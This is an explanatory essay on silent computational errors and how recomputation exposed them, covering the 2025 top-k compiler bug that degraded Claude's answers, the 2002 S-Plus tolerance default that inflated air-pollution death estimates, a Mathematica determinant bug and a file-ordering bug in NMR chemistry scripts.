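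Developers who watch only the training loss will miss much of the corruption. Google's engineers made Gemini's whole training system deterministic, so that the same inputs always gave exactly the same outputs, which helped them trace problems to faulty hardware. Without determinism, rounding can make two correct runs differ slightly, so a small hardware error looks like an ordinary rounding difference.

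### The top-k fault in Claude, 2025

In August 2025 a compiler error degraded some answers from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, although the chips were working correctly. Anthropic described the error that September in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), along with two unrelated faults that overlapped with it.

When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then picks one at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance. To avoid nonsense, it considers only the most likely tokens, just enough to make up 99 or 99.9 percent of the total probability. Finding them requires ranking the tokens, but their probabilities are spread over dozens of chips because the model is too big for one. On Google's TPU accelerators, Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a shortcut that quickly finds the k most likely tokens for a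 chosen number k. The shortcut could make mistakes among the least likely candidates, but these should hardly matter.

But a bug in XLA, the TPU compiler, sometimes made this step return completely wrong results and could even drop the most likely token. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 90, 6, 3 and 1 percent. If the first is dropped and the software scales the others up to total 100 percent, the second candidate's probability rises from 6 to 60 percent. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together).

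Anthropic had come close to finding the bug eight months earlier. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most likely token at "temperature zero", a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a default compiler setting. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the default let the compiler do some operations in the more precise 32-bit format. Two operations could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the software could drop the most likely one.

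In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed code that corrected this mismatch. The engineers thought they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround. They did not know that the workaround had also been masking the top-k bug.

Anthropic's tests graded the quality of Claude's answers. Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so its scores did not show the decline users were reporting. The company also admitted that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and it did not run them continuously on the systems that served the public. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to find examples of the fault.

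The two other faults added to the confusion. One had been sending some requests to the wrong type of server since 5 August, and affected 16 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour. The other sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users of different models and services therefore reported different problems, and many users had none.

Anthropic first saw the top-k fault in its Haiku 3.5 model and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. It then noticed that complaints about another model, Opus 3, fitted the same pattern, and withdrew the code there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually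 gave the compiler's engineers a short program that triggered the bug but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Users had no practical way to check an answer by recomputing it, because Claude chooses tokens at random and can answer the same question differently even when everything works. They could only report that the answers seemed worse. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits their detailed reports with helping to identify the faults. The log first mentioned the Haiku problem on 9 September, about two weeks after it began, whereas the Pentium flaw took more than a year to become public.

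Anthropic could have compared the shortcut with an exact ranking at any time. During the investigation, it found that exact ranking, which had once been too slow, now reduced efficiency only slightly, and it switched to exact ranking permanently. Apparently nobody had checked whether the shortcut was still needed.

The company had also dismissed an earlier round of complaints. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he said (quoted in Willison, 2024). That may well have been true then, but by 2025 Claude ran on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations, so using the same model file no longer guaranteed the same calculations.

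Roune, who led software development for an earlier generation of TPUs, says the approximate top-k operation was new and evidently hadn't been tested enough. Roune calls intermittent wrong results the worst kind of software bug and warns that this one could have led to dangerous medical advice, but cites no case in which it did.

After the incident, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and began running them on its live systems. Users complained again in 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company could immediately rule out a fault in the systems that run the model. It traced the complaints to changes in its products.

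### Recomputing without doubling the cost

The obvious protection is to do every calculation twice. Carson and Hercík (2024) note in *The Detection and Correction of Silent Errors in Pipelined Krylov Subspace Methods* that this takes twice the time or twice the hardware. Comparing two results can reveal an error, and a third can show which result to reject. Designers of aircraft and spacecraft have long accepted this overhead and never stopped using double computation. For a training run like Llama 3's, it would require another 16,384 processors or twice the training time.

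Repeating a calculation on the same core is easier to arrange but may not catch an error. Carson and Hercík assume that errors are momentary, in which case a second attempt will usually succeed. But Meta's core 59 calculated 1.1⁵³ three times in a row and got 0 every time. To catch a permanent defect like that, the second calculation has to run on different hardware.

Ma and colleagues suggest recomputing only part of a training run. One extra group of chips would repeat the work of one of the other groups at each step and compare gradients. With 100 groups, this adds about 1 percent to the hardware and, if the groups take turns, checks each of them every hundredth step. This would soon expose a chip that errs constantly. If a chip errs only once in several weeks, each error has a 1 in 100 chance of being caught, and many others may already have affected the model. The researchers also tried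 a checksum-based method that uses fewer resources, but it did not detect the errors reliably.

Another option is to recompute only when something looks suspicious. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) presents a method that flags potentially harmful changes to a model's weights and then repeats the latest training step. It worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, but it may miss small errors because it looks for harmful changes.

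Developers can also choose in advance which calculations to repeat. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into small models and found that some calculations were much more vulnerable than others. During the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, errors did the most lasting damage in the part that determines which words bear on one another. Recomputing that part and using less computationally demanding safeguards elsewhere kept training close to normal and added between 1.65 and 6.76 percent to the running time. Those figures depend on how realistic the artificial errors were. Many simulations flip a single bit in a number, but when *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor, most of the resulting errors were of other kinds.

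None of these methods is designed to catch a compiler error like the one in Claude, which two healthy chips can both reproduce. A useful second calculation would have to rank the tokens by another method or use a different compiler. It could be run on a small sample, mostly before the code went into service.

Roune describes two ways of doing this at another company. One was to write a simple second version of every operation, so that engineers could compare the compiler's results with it. The other was a program that made existing tests more complicated without changing the correct answer, turning one test into 20. Roune's manager said this work had found more bugs in two weeks than the whole team had found in the previous year.

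AI has made such searches much faster. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI agents to look for errors in LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. In one afternoon, Lebar spent more than $10,000 and found hundreds of plausible bugs, many of which would make a compiler silently produce incorrect code. A newer model came out the day after the article appeared, and Lebar's first trials suggested that it could find each serious bug for about a fifth of the price.

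## A default setting that inflated air-pollution deaths, found in 2002

In 2002 a team at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a default setting in its statistical software had inflated its estimate of how much the death rate in American cities rises after an increase in airborne soot and dust. The estimate was about 50% too high. By default, the software, S-Plus, stopped repeating a calculation once the results changed by less than 0.001, which was too soon for this problem.

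The research, known as the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study, covered the 90 largest cities in the United States from 1987 to 1994. The Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and industry fund jointly, paid for it, partly to check earlier work. Nearly 40 smaller studies had linked daily pollution to daily deaths and illness, but they had used a variety of methods. The institute's vice president told a Senate committee that one open question was whether a more systematic study would find the same results (O'Keefe, 2002, *Health Effects of Particulate Matter*).

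### Separating particles from season and weather

The study measured PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across, which are small enough to inhale. They have only a slight effect on the number of deaths from day to day. Jonathan Samet, the team's leader, told the U.S. Senate that about 100 people die in Chicago each day (*Senate Hearing 107-1011*). By the team's original estimate, an extra 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre of air would add about two deaths there every five days. Chance alone makes a daily count of 100 vary by about 10 in either direction, so nobody could see the effect, or a mistake in its size, by looking at the counts.

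Season and weather matter far more. Deaths rise during influenza epidemics and in extreme temperatures, and pollution changes with season and weather. Simply comparing polluted days with clean ones would therefore mix the effect of particles with the effects of cold, heat and influenza.

To separate them, researchers used a generalized additive model, a method that the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani described in 1986. A simplified version for one city looks like this:

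log(expected deaths) = α + β × PM10 + s₁(temperature) + s₂(date) + day of the week

The researchers wanted to estimate β. If PM10 is in units of 10 micrograms per cubic metre, a β of 0.005 means that each extra unit raises deaths by about 0.5 percent. The terms s₁ and s₂ are smooth curves. The program works out their shapes from the data, so the researcher does not need to know them in advance, which made the method popular. The researcher decides only how much each curve may bend, by setting its "degrees of freedom". One degree of freedom gives a straight line. The Johns Hopkins team typically allowed the date curve seven degrees of freedom per year so that it could follow the seasons.

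### A loop that stops too early

Ordinary linear regression has an exact solution, which a computer can calculate directly. A generalized additive model with several smooth curves has to be fitted by successive approximation, and S-Plus did this with a procedure called backfitting. All the terms start at zero, and the program then goes round a loop:

1. It subtracts the current date and temperature curves from the data and estimates the pollution effect from what is left.
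2. It subtracts the pollution effect and the temperature curve, then smooths the remainder to get a new date curve.
3. It subtracts the pollution effect and the date curve, then smooths the remainder to get a new temperature curve.
4. It measures how well the whole model fits. If the fit has changed by less than a set amount since the last pass, it stops. Otherwise it goes back to the first step.

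The set amount is the convergence tolerance, and the number of passes also has a limit. An outer loop with its own tolerance and limit repeats the whole procedure because deaths are counts.

A small change between passes may mean that the program is close to the answer, or that it is approaching the answer very slowly. Suppose a model has only two terms, pollution and season, both measured on a standard scale. The true effect of pollution is 5 and that of season is 20, in arbitrary units, and the loop stops when the pollution estimate changes by less than 1. On the first pass the season term is still zero, so the program attributes part of the seasonal effect to pollution. Each later pass multiplies the remaining error by the square of the correlation between pollution and season.

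| Pass | Pollution estimate, correlation 0.3 | Pollution estimate, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00 | 23.00 |
| 2 | 5.54 | 19.58 |
| 3 | 5.05 (stops) | 16.81 |
| 4 | | 14.57 |
| 5 | | 12.75 |
| 6 | | 11.28 |
| 7 | | 10.08 |
| 8 | | 9.12 (stops) |

When the two terms hardly overlap, the loop stops close to the correct value of 5. When they overlap heavily, it stops at 9.12, which is 82 percent too high. If the true effect of pollution had been 50, the loop would have stopped at 54.12. The error would be the same size, but it would amount to only 8 percent, and few researchers would have cared. (With a negative correlation the estimate would come out too low instead.)

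S-Plus measured convergence by the fit of the whole model, not by the pollution estimate, which probably made it more likely to stop too early. Particles account for so little of the daily variation in deaths that the program can shift part of an effect from pollution to season with almost no change in the fit.

Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, identified the two conditions that made the default settings unsafe: a small effect, and at least two smooth curves in the model. Air-pollution studies usually met both. The article compares the defaults with much stricter values, and reports that the makers of S-Plus had already tightened the defaults in a new version. The same values applied to the inner and outer loops:

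| Setting | Default in version 3.4 | Dominici and colleagues' values | New default in version 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence tolerance | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Maximum number of passes | 10 | 1,000 | 30 |

### A test with a known answer

Changing the settings changed the results, but this did not prove that the new results were better, because nobody knows the true effect of particles on deaths in a real city. So the team simulated data with a known effect.

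The researchers began with deaths among people over 75 in Pittsburgh. They fitted the model to the real figures and treated the resulting estimate, 0.51 percent for each 10 micrograms, as the true effect for the test. They then used the fitted model to generate 1,000 artificial records of daily deaths, which differed only by chance, and analysed each record in three ways.

With the default settings, the estimates were on average 36 percent too high, or about 0.69 percent instead of 0.51. Stricter settings cut the error to 7 percent. The third method, an older kind of regression that uses "natural cubic splines", was off by 2 percent. The researcher chooses in advance the points where each curve can change shape. The curves then become ordinary regression terms, which the computer can estimate together with the pollution effect, without backfitting.

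The team repeated the test with LOESS, another common way of drawing the smooth curves, and a true effect of 0.53 percent. The defaults overstated the effect by 42 percent, the strict settings by 18 percent and the older regression by 9 percent. The tolerance was the largest source of error in both tests but not the only one. Generalized additive models are designed to allow some bias in return for steadier estimates, and no tolerance setting will remove that bias. When the team allowed the date curve only three degrees of freedom a year, tightening the tolerance helped much less. The default settings then overstated the effect by 22 to 24 percent and the strict ones by 17 to 18 percent.

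Further trials confirmed the pattern seen in the invented example. In Pittsburgh, the correlation between measured PM10 and the level predicted from date and temperature was 0.60. When the researchers varied this correlation between 0 and 0.9, the error from the default settings grew as the correlation rose. The percentage error also grew when they made the true effect smaller.

Pittsburgh might have been unusual, so the team also generated 100 artificial records for each of the 90 cities and combined them into 100 national estimates. With the default settings, all 100 estimates were higher than the true value, while those from the older regression were centred on it. This second test may have favoured the older regression because the data came from a model of that type, but the older regression still did best in the Pittsburgh tests, where the data came from generalized additive models.

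### The 90 cities again

The researchers then reanalysed the real deaths. The table gives the increase in deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre, with the standard error, a measure of the statistical uncertainty:

| Method | Increase in deaths | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized additive model, default settings | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| Generalized additive model, strict settings | 0.27% | 0.05 |
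| Older regression, same flexibility | 0.21% | 0.06 |
| Older regression, three degrees of freedom a year for date | 0.31% | 0.05 |

Correcting the faulty settings lowered the estimate from 0.41 to 0.27 percent. The further drop to 0.21 came from using a different model. Newspapers combined the two drops. Revkin (2002) wrote in the New York Times article *Data Revised on Soot in Air and Deaths* that the new estimate was half the old one, and the Los Angeles Times' *Air Pollution Deaths Overstated, Study Finds* (2002) made the same comparison. O'Keefe's testimony also went from 0.41 to 0.21 without mentioning 0.27.

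Researchers can reasonably disagree about which model to use, but stopping a calculation too soon is a mistake. *New Problems for an Old Design* (Samet, Dominici and colleagues, 2002) warned against treating any one model as correct. The last two rows of the table differ only in how closely the date curve can follow the seasons, and their estimates differ by 0.10 percentage points. The default settings had moved the estimate by 0.14 percentage points, so the error could easily be mistaken for the effect of a reasonable choice of model.

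The results for single cities were less stable than the average. According to O'Keefe, a panel that reviewed the new work for the Health Effects Institute found that most of these results had changed and that more were now zero or negative.

### The second fault: understated uncertainty

The same part of S-Plus had a second fault, which people often confuse with the first. It made the standard errors too small, so the results looked more certain than they were. It did not affect the estimates, and stricter tolerances did not fix it.

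An estimate of pollution's effect is more uncertain when pollution nearly always changes with season and weather, because the data then contain little information about pollution alone. Calculating that uncertainty exactly would have required a table with a row and a column for every day of the study, or about 8.5 million entries for the eight years from 1987 to 1994. *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* (Dominici, McDermott and Hastie, 2004) explains that S-Plus instead treated the smooth curves as straight lines. A straight line cannot follow the seasonal rise and fall of pollution, so the program counted much of that movement as variation independent of season and reported too small a standard error.

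Tim Ramsay, Rick Burnett and Daniel Krewski described this fault in *Epidemiology*, and a group at Emory University found it independently. In *A New Variance Estimator for Parameters of Semiparametric Generalized Additive Models* (2005), Flanders, Klein and Tolbert of the Emory group recall that in simulations the reported variance could be as much as 50 percent too low, which makes the standard error, its square root, about 29 percent too small. The group also found that the standard errors from SAS, a competing statistical package, were too small. A researcher who checked S-Plus results in SAS could therefore have seen the two agree when both were wrong.

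The error was usually milder than that. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value about 95 times in 100. In simulations based on Atlanta's emergency-room visits, the intervals from SAS contained it 89 to 93 times. In an extreme case, with only 50 days of data and very flexible curves, they contained it 72 times. In one real result on nitrogen dioxide and heart disease, the correct standard error was about 10 percent larger than the one SAS calculated.

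This fault had almost no effect on the average for the 90 cities because of the way the team had combined the results, but studies of a single city were not protected in this way. Estimates differ between cities because each one is uncertain and because particles may really be more harmful in some places than in others. If the software understates the uncertainty within each city, the calculation attributes more of the variation to real differences between cities. The total variation stays about the same, as Samet and colleagues point out, and the uncertainty of the average depends on that total.

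Dominici and colleagues later wrote an extension to S-Plus, gam.exact, that calculates the correct standard errors without building the whole table. Hastie, one of the two inventors of the method, helped write it.

### How the error came to light

In the spring of 2002, the Johns Hopkins researchers were testing how much their results depended on their assumptions when they came across, by chance, what O'Keefe called "a generally unknown aspect of S-Plus". By 20 May the president of the Health Effects Institute was writing to people about the smaller estimates. The team sent its new analysis to scientists and officials by fax and email and put it on a website on 4 June, and the New York Times reported it the next day.

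Ramsay and Burnett, at the government department Health Canada, may have discovered the effect before the Johns Hopkins team. The Canadian statistician Reid says in the lecture slides *Statistics in the News* (2005) that they did, and that this is less well known. Samet and colleagues credit the Canadians with finding the fault in the standard errors and their own group with finding the fault in the tolerance. The Health Effects Institute's *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003) mentions both institutions but does not state which one found which fault.

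How long the error went undetected is also uncertain. Flanders and colleagues trace the use of these models in air-pollution research to a 1994 proposal, which would make it about eight years at most. The biostatistician Pagano (2002) put it at five years in *Computers don't make mistakes, people do*.

Recomputing the results would have taken almost no effort. The deaths, weather and pollution readings were public, and a researcher with S-Plus only had to change four numbers and rerun the analysis. If the answer changed, the first run had stopped too soon. The loose settings presumably made sense when computers were slow, but by 2002, according to Samet and colleagues, much stricter ones added little to the computing time. The approximate ranking in Claude's software had likewise stayed in use after the exact method became practical.

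### Why so many groups missed it

Air pollution was well studied. The Los Angeles Times counted more than 100 scientific papers on particles and health, and many of the researchers were expert statisticians. According to a press report quoted in Reid's slides, the default had gone unchecked for years "despite significant statistical expertise in all the groups".

Their expertise did not help because they had all left the setting at its default. Dominici and colleagues write that using the defaults was standard practice in environmental epidemiology until they began to investigate. When a second group studied another city, it collected new data, which guarded against bad measurements and local coincidences. But it fitted the same kind of model with the same S-Plus function, which stopped at the same tolerance, so the groups' results agreed partly because they used the same software.

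The 90-city study shared this weakness with the earlier studies it was meant to check, but it improved on them by treating every city alike and by not selecting cities for their results. Jane Koenig, a consultant on the EPA's review, told Revkin that the study was supposed to be the reanalysis that gave everyone confidence.

There is some evidence that researchers had stopped making a useful comparison. According to Flanders and colleagues, Joel Schwartz, who introduced these flexible models to the field, at first presented them as a supplement to an older type of regression, so readers could compare the two. Over the next decade the flexible models almost completely replaced the older ones. The comparison might have exposed the fault, because the older method did not use backfitting, but researchers could also have attributed any difference to the choice of model. Researchers do not seem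 ever to have routinely checked the tolerance itself.

People disagreed about whose mistake it was. The Los Angeles Times called it a glitch in the software. Revkin wrote that the researchers had used standard settings instead of adjusting the program to their problem. Pagano, who taught at Harvard, also blamed the users, but gently, saying that an excellent program can make people forget how complex it is. Both sides have a point. S-Plus let users change the tolerance, and no single value suits every problem. But a loop that meets its tolerance ends normally, and 0.41 percent looks as final as 0.27 percent. The makers chose the default without knowing about this use of it, and the users accepted it because they didn't know it mattered. Dominici and colleagues wanted distributors to supply stricter defaults and researchers to test regularly whether their findings depended on the settings.

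### The EPA's review

The discovery came while the EPA was reviewing its air-quality limits, as American law periodically requires. The agency was finishing a long summary of the evidence on particles, called the Criteria Document, and had published a third draft in May 2002. The draft featured the 90-city study and others like it prominently, and the agency was also using their estimates to calculate how many people particles harm.

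The EPA decided it had to check every important study that had used generalized additive models. It identified nearly 40 published articles and asked their authors to reanalyse the data by other methods. A panel of epidemiologists and statisticians appointed by the Health Effects Institute reviewed the new results, and the institute published them in 2003. The recomputation took dozens of people, though one researcher could have done it quickly in the 1990s.

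Revkin had reported that the EPA expected to finish its review and issue new rules by the end of 2003. According to the EPA's *Air Quality Criteria for Particulate Matter*, the agency completed the Criteria Document in October 2004. The software fault caused only part of the delay, because the EPA was also revising the text to answer comments and include new research.

Industry representatives said the error cast doubt on the science behind the rules. But John Graham, the White House official who oversaw regulation and had often questioned the need for it, told the New York Times that the correction would significantly reduce some estimates of the benefits of cleaner air, but that it did not call into question the link between pollution and early death.

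The figures support him. The corrected estimate, 0.27 percent, is more than five times its standard error, and the lowest estimate, 0.21 percent, is three and a half times its own. Samet and colleagues put the probability that the true effect is above zero at practically 1, both before and after the correction. The new estimates also held up when the team adjusted for ozone and other gases.

Studies that had never used the faulty method also found that deaths rose with particulate pollution. A 2004 World Health Organization table, reproduced by GreenFacts, includes 26 single-city estimates made without generalized additive models. On average, deaths rose by 0.55 percent for each 10 micrograms of PM10, or by 0.4 percent after adjusting for journals' tendency to favour positive results. The link therefore did not depend on the tolerance in S-Plus, although these figures cannot show how large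 the effect is in the United States, because they are higher than the 90-city average and come from different places. Colburn and Johnson (2003) made the same argument in Science, in *Air Pollution Concerns Not Changed by S-PLUS Flaw*, citing many other studies.

The evidence on long-term exposure came from two large American studies that did not use the software that caused the error. They had followed people for years and compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities. They suggested that particles affect mortality about ten times as much as the daily studies indicate, a gap that Samet told the Senate he could not fully explain. The Health Effects Institute had already given the original data from both studies to a new team, which audited the records and tried other methods of analysis. One of the studies had found that people in the most polluted city had a 17 percent higher risk of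 death than people in the least polluted, and the new team calculated 18 percent.

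## Two research errors exposed by a second program or computer

The air-pollution groups all used the same software and settings. In two smaller cases, one in mathematics and one in chemistry, researchers instead repeated a calculation with a different program or computer and got a different answer.

### Wrong determinants in Mathematica, 2013

Computer algebra systems such as Mathematica and Maple can work exactly with whole numbers of any length, so there should be no rounding errors. Durán, Pérez and Varona relied on this and got completely wrong results, as they describe in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* (2014).

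They were trying to extend a theorem about determinants. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers, called a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc. Larger determinants also need only multiplication, addition and subtraction, so a matrix of whole numbers always has a whole-number determinant.

Karlin and Szegő's theorem, published around 1960, is about orthogonal polynomials, a sequence P₀, P₁, P₂, … constructed from a chosen set of points and weights. If the values of an even number of consecutive polynomials at the same number of consecutive points are arranged in a grid, the grid's determinant is always positive.

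Durán and his two colleagues suspected that this was also true of some sets of nonconsecutive polynomials. They could not prove it, so they used a computer to look for a negative determinant, which would disprove it. One of them found apparent counterexamples using Mathematica, but another tried the same cases in Maple and found that they were not counterexamples.

The mathematicians reworked their own algorithms from scratch and concluded that one of the two programs had to be wrong. Two further results showed that it was Mathematica. It produced "counterexamples" to a proven theorem of Karlin and Szegő, which gave the mathematicians an unplanned check against a known result. It also gave different outputs when they ran it again with the same inputs.

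Their calculation was too complicated to convince anyone else, so they devised a simpler demonstration:

1. Fill a 14 × 14 matrix with random whole numbers from −99 to 99.
2. Multiply each column by a different power of 10, from 10¹²³ to 10¹⁴¹².
3. Add a random whole number from −999 to 999 to every entry, so that the entries don't all end in long strings of zeros.
4. Ask Mathematica for the determinant twice.

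The two answers often differed. In the published example, both had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large. An earlier version of the article, *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013), reports that Maple and a third system, Sage, gave the correct value.

| Calculation | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Mathematica, first attempt | −3.263 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ |
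| Mathematica, second attempt | −8.158 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ |
| Maple and Sage | 1.951 × 10⁹⁷⁶² |

In this case, running the same program again often exposed the error, with no extra software and in almost no time. Even so, the mathematicians did not report the fault to Wolfram Research, Mathematica's maker, until October 2013, nearly three years after the release of version 8, the earliest version in which they found it. A support employee agreed that it was "a serious mistake". Version 10, released in June 2014, gave correct results for the random matrices but still gave wrong ones for some matrices from the original research.

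### What outsiders could learn about the cause

Wolfram does not publish Mathematica's source code, so the mathematicians could not find the cause or work out which matrices were at risk. *Applications of the Gauss-Jordan algorithm, done right* (2014) suggests that the program used too few prime numbers, or primes that were too small.

A program can reconstruct a large determinant from its remainders when divided by several primes. For example, the matrix with rows 7, 3 and 2, 5 has determinant 29. A standard formula, the Hadamard bound, shows in advance that the determinant must lie between −42 and 42. Its remainders are 1 when divided by 7 and 3 when divided by 13, and 29 is the only number in that range that fits both. If the program used 5 and 7 instead, the remainders would be 4 and 1, which fit −41, −6 and 29. A program that took the number nearest zero would then return −6 without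 any warning.

In this simple form, the explanation does not match the evidence. Using too few primes should make the answer too small, but Mathematica's answers were far too large.

Daniel Lichtblau, a developer at Wolfram, gave a fuller account on the company's forum, in a 2014 discussion named after the article. The first example had exposed a typing mistake in the code, which the company corrected in version 10. A deeper fault remained, which Wolfram learned of only in August 2014 and fixed in version 10.0.2, after the article had appeared. Lichtblau's only explanation was that this fault came with a newer, faster method of calculating determinants. He dated the problem to version 9, although the mathematicians had found wrong determinants in version 8.

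Another employee pointed out that Wolfram ran millions of tests on every version. Users in the same discussion found ways to check a determinant within Mathematica. One calculated the determinant of the inverse matrix and divided 1 by it, which should give the original determinant. The result agreed with a rough calculation that kept only ten digits of each entry, and with the output of a program another user had written.

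Sage, whose code is public, also had a determinant bug, which *Beyond the black box* (2016) traces through the code. In January 2013, one version never finished calculating the determinant of a large matrix. To find a determinant's remainder after division by a large prime, it used its code for ordinary whole-number determinants, which in turn relied on remainders for primes. Outsiders could trace this bug in the code, which they could not do with Mathematica. But the comparison is a little unfair, because a program that never finishes has obviously failed, whereas Mathematica's answers looked normal.

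The false counterexamples could have led the mathematicians to abandon a conjecture that might be true. They caught the error before publishing and name no published result that it invalidated. Nobody would work out a determinant with nearly 10,000 digits on paper, so they had not given up a habit of checking by hand. They had trusted Mathematica completely because the calculation involved only whole numbers and polynomials.

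They now recommend using at least two systems whenever a person can't easily verify the answer. Their article includes a case where this would fail, because Mathematica and Maple both gave 0 for the average of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| as x and y range from 0 to 1. That quantity is never negative and is nearly always positive, so its average cannot be 0. Lichtblau got the correct answer, 4/π or about 1.27, by entering the problem in Mathematica in a different form.

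Some errors are hard to remove without losing correct answers. Mathematica gave a complex number for another integral whose value had to be real. When Wolfram's developers changed a test version to leave this integral unsolved, it also stopped solving closely related integrals that it had previously got right.

### File order in the Willoughby–Hoye scripts, 2019

Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to work out the structure of a molecule. NMR measures a "chemical shift" for atoms in the molecule, in parts per million (ppm). Chemists also calculate the shifts expected for each candidate structure and see which candidate best fits the measurements. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a guide to these calculations in the journal Nature Protocols, including Python scripts.

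A flexible molecule switches between several shapes, called conformers, and its chemical shift is an average over all of them. Lower-energy conformers are more common, so they count for more in the average. The script gave each conformer a weight proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is its energy above the lowest one, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At the script's setting of 298 kelvin (25 °C), two conformers that differ by 1 kilocalorie per mole get weights of about 84 and 16 percent.

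Each conformer had two files, one containing its energy and the other its chemical shifts. Willoughby's *nmr-data_compilation.py* (2013) got a list of files from the operating system and separated the energy files from the shift files. It then paired the first energy with the first set of shifts, the second with the second, and so on. This works only if both groups are in the same order. Windows 10 listed them in matching order, but Linux does not guarantee any order. The script read each conformer's number from the file name but never used it to check that the pairs matched.

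Suppose the more common of the two conformers has a shift of 172 ppm and the other 174. The correct weighted average is 172.3. If the script swaps the energies, it gets 173.7, which looks just as reasonable. No file is missing and the script finishes normally.

The error came to light in the summer of 2019, when Yuheng Luo, a graduate student, was checking calculations for a study of compounds from cyanobacteria. The study was almost ready for publication, according to the University of Hawaiʻi's *UH team finds NMR computation glitch* (2019). Luo's results did not match those the group already had. Bender (2019), in *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, reports that students then ran the script on their own computers and found that the answer depended on the operating system. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives the values for one example:

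| Operating system | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 (a version of Linux) | 172.4 |

The largest difference is 0.8 ppm. Chemistry World warns that errors could be much larger for other molecules, because the script could mix up any two conformers. Even small errors might matter in work like the Hawaiʻi group's, where each compound had eight possible forms that are hard to distinguish by NMR.

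Rui Sun, one of Luo's professors, added a line that sorted the files and a check that warned users about possible mismatches. The group told the scripts' creators, who welcomed the correction, and Nature Protocols published an addendum to the guide in July 2020.

Reports that the error might affect more than 100 papers were based on how many had cited the guide, 158 at the time. Some of those papers never used the scripts. Rob Keyzers, a chemist in New Zealand who had cited the guide that year, told Bender that his group had not used the faulty script. Results from running it on Windows 10 should be correct, and on other systems an error might be too small to change which structure fitted best. Neither Bender nor Chemistry World names a published paper whose conclusion was wrong. Readers can't easily tell which papers are at risk, because chemists rarely state which operating system they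 used.

Anyone who still had the files could easily have recomputed the averages, because other software had already done the difficult calculations. But a second run on the same computer might well have repeated the error, so it helped that Luo's group had several kinds of computer. Philip Williams, who led the research, said people tend to assume that a program "always spits out the correct answer". The accounts contain no evidence that chemists had once checked these averages by hand and then stopped.

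The script was short and its code had been public for five years, but apparently no one except the Hawaiʻi group had noticed the flaw. The open code helped them find the cause once they had noticed a discrepancy. Their paper advised users to test noncommercial software on their own systems before relying on it. The fault in Mathematica, an expensive commercial product, suggests that the advice should apply to all software.

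### Looking for disagreements on purpose

Much scientific software depends on numerical libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other programs can use. Di Franco, Guo and Rubio-González (2017), in *A Comprehensive Study of Real-World Numerical Bug Characteristics*, examined 828 bug reports and proposed corrections from five widely used libraries and judged 269 of them to be numerical bugs:

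| Type of bug | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: the mathematics or its programming is wrong | 99 | 37% |
| Special values: the function mishandles infinity or "not a number" | 76 | 28% |
| Convergence: a step-by-step approximation goes wrong | 56 | 21% |
| Accuracy: rounding spoils the result | 38 | 14% |

The S-Plus fault would probably belong in the third group. The total does not mean that a third of all bugs in these libraries are numerical, because for the two largest collections of reports, the researchers searched for words such as "overflow" and "rounding" and sampled randomly from the matches. They also worked mostly from bugs that developers had already confirmed and fixed, so errors nobody had noticed are missing.

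A user of the NumPy library filled a table with a million copies of a number just above 132 and asked for the average. NumPy returned 133.97 because each addition introduced a small rounding error, and the errors accumulated. An average cannot exceed the highest number in the data, so a glance at the data would have exposed the mistake. Some developers thought that more precise arithmetic would require too much computation, and closed the report without fixing the fault.

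Programmers can find errors that users haven't reported by giving the same problem to several libraries and comparing the answers. In *Discovering Discrepancies in Numerical Libraries*, Vanover, Deng and Rubio-González (2020) built FPDiff, which does this automatically. They applied it to four libraries, concentrating on special functions, a standard set used in physics and other fields.

FPDiff first has to identify which functions should give the same answers. It can't rely on names, because two libraries may use the same name for different functions or different names for the same one. Instead, it runs every function on 40 easy inputs and groups those whose answers agree. It then tests each group on harder inputs, including infinity, values that a search has shown to cause disagreement, and values that the developers of one library had chosen for their own tests. The developers' values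 exposed more than three times as many inaccuracies as those found by the search.

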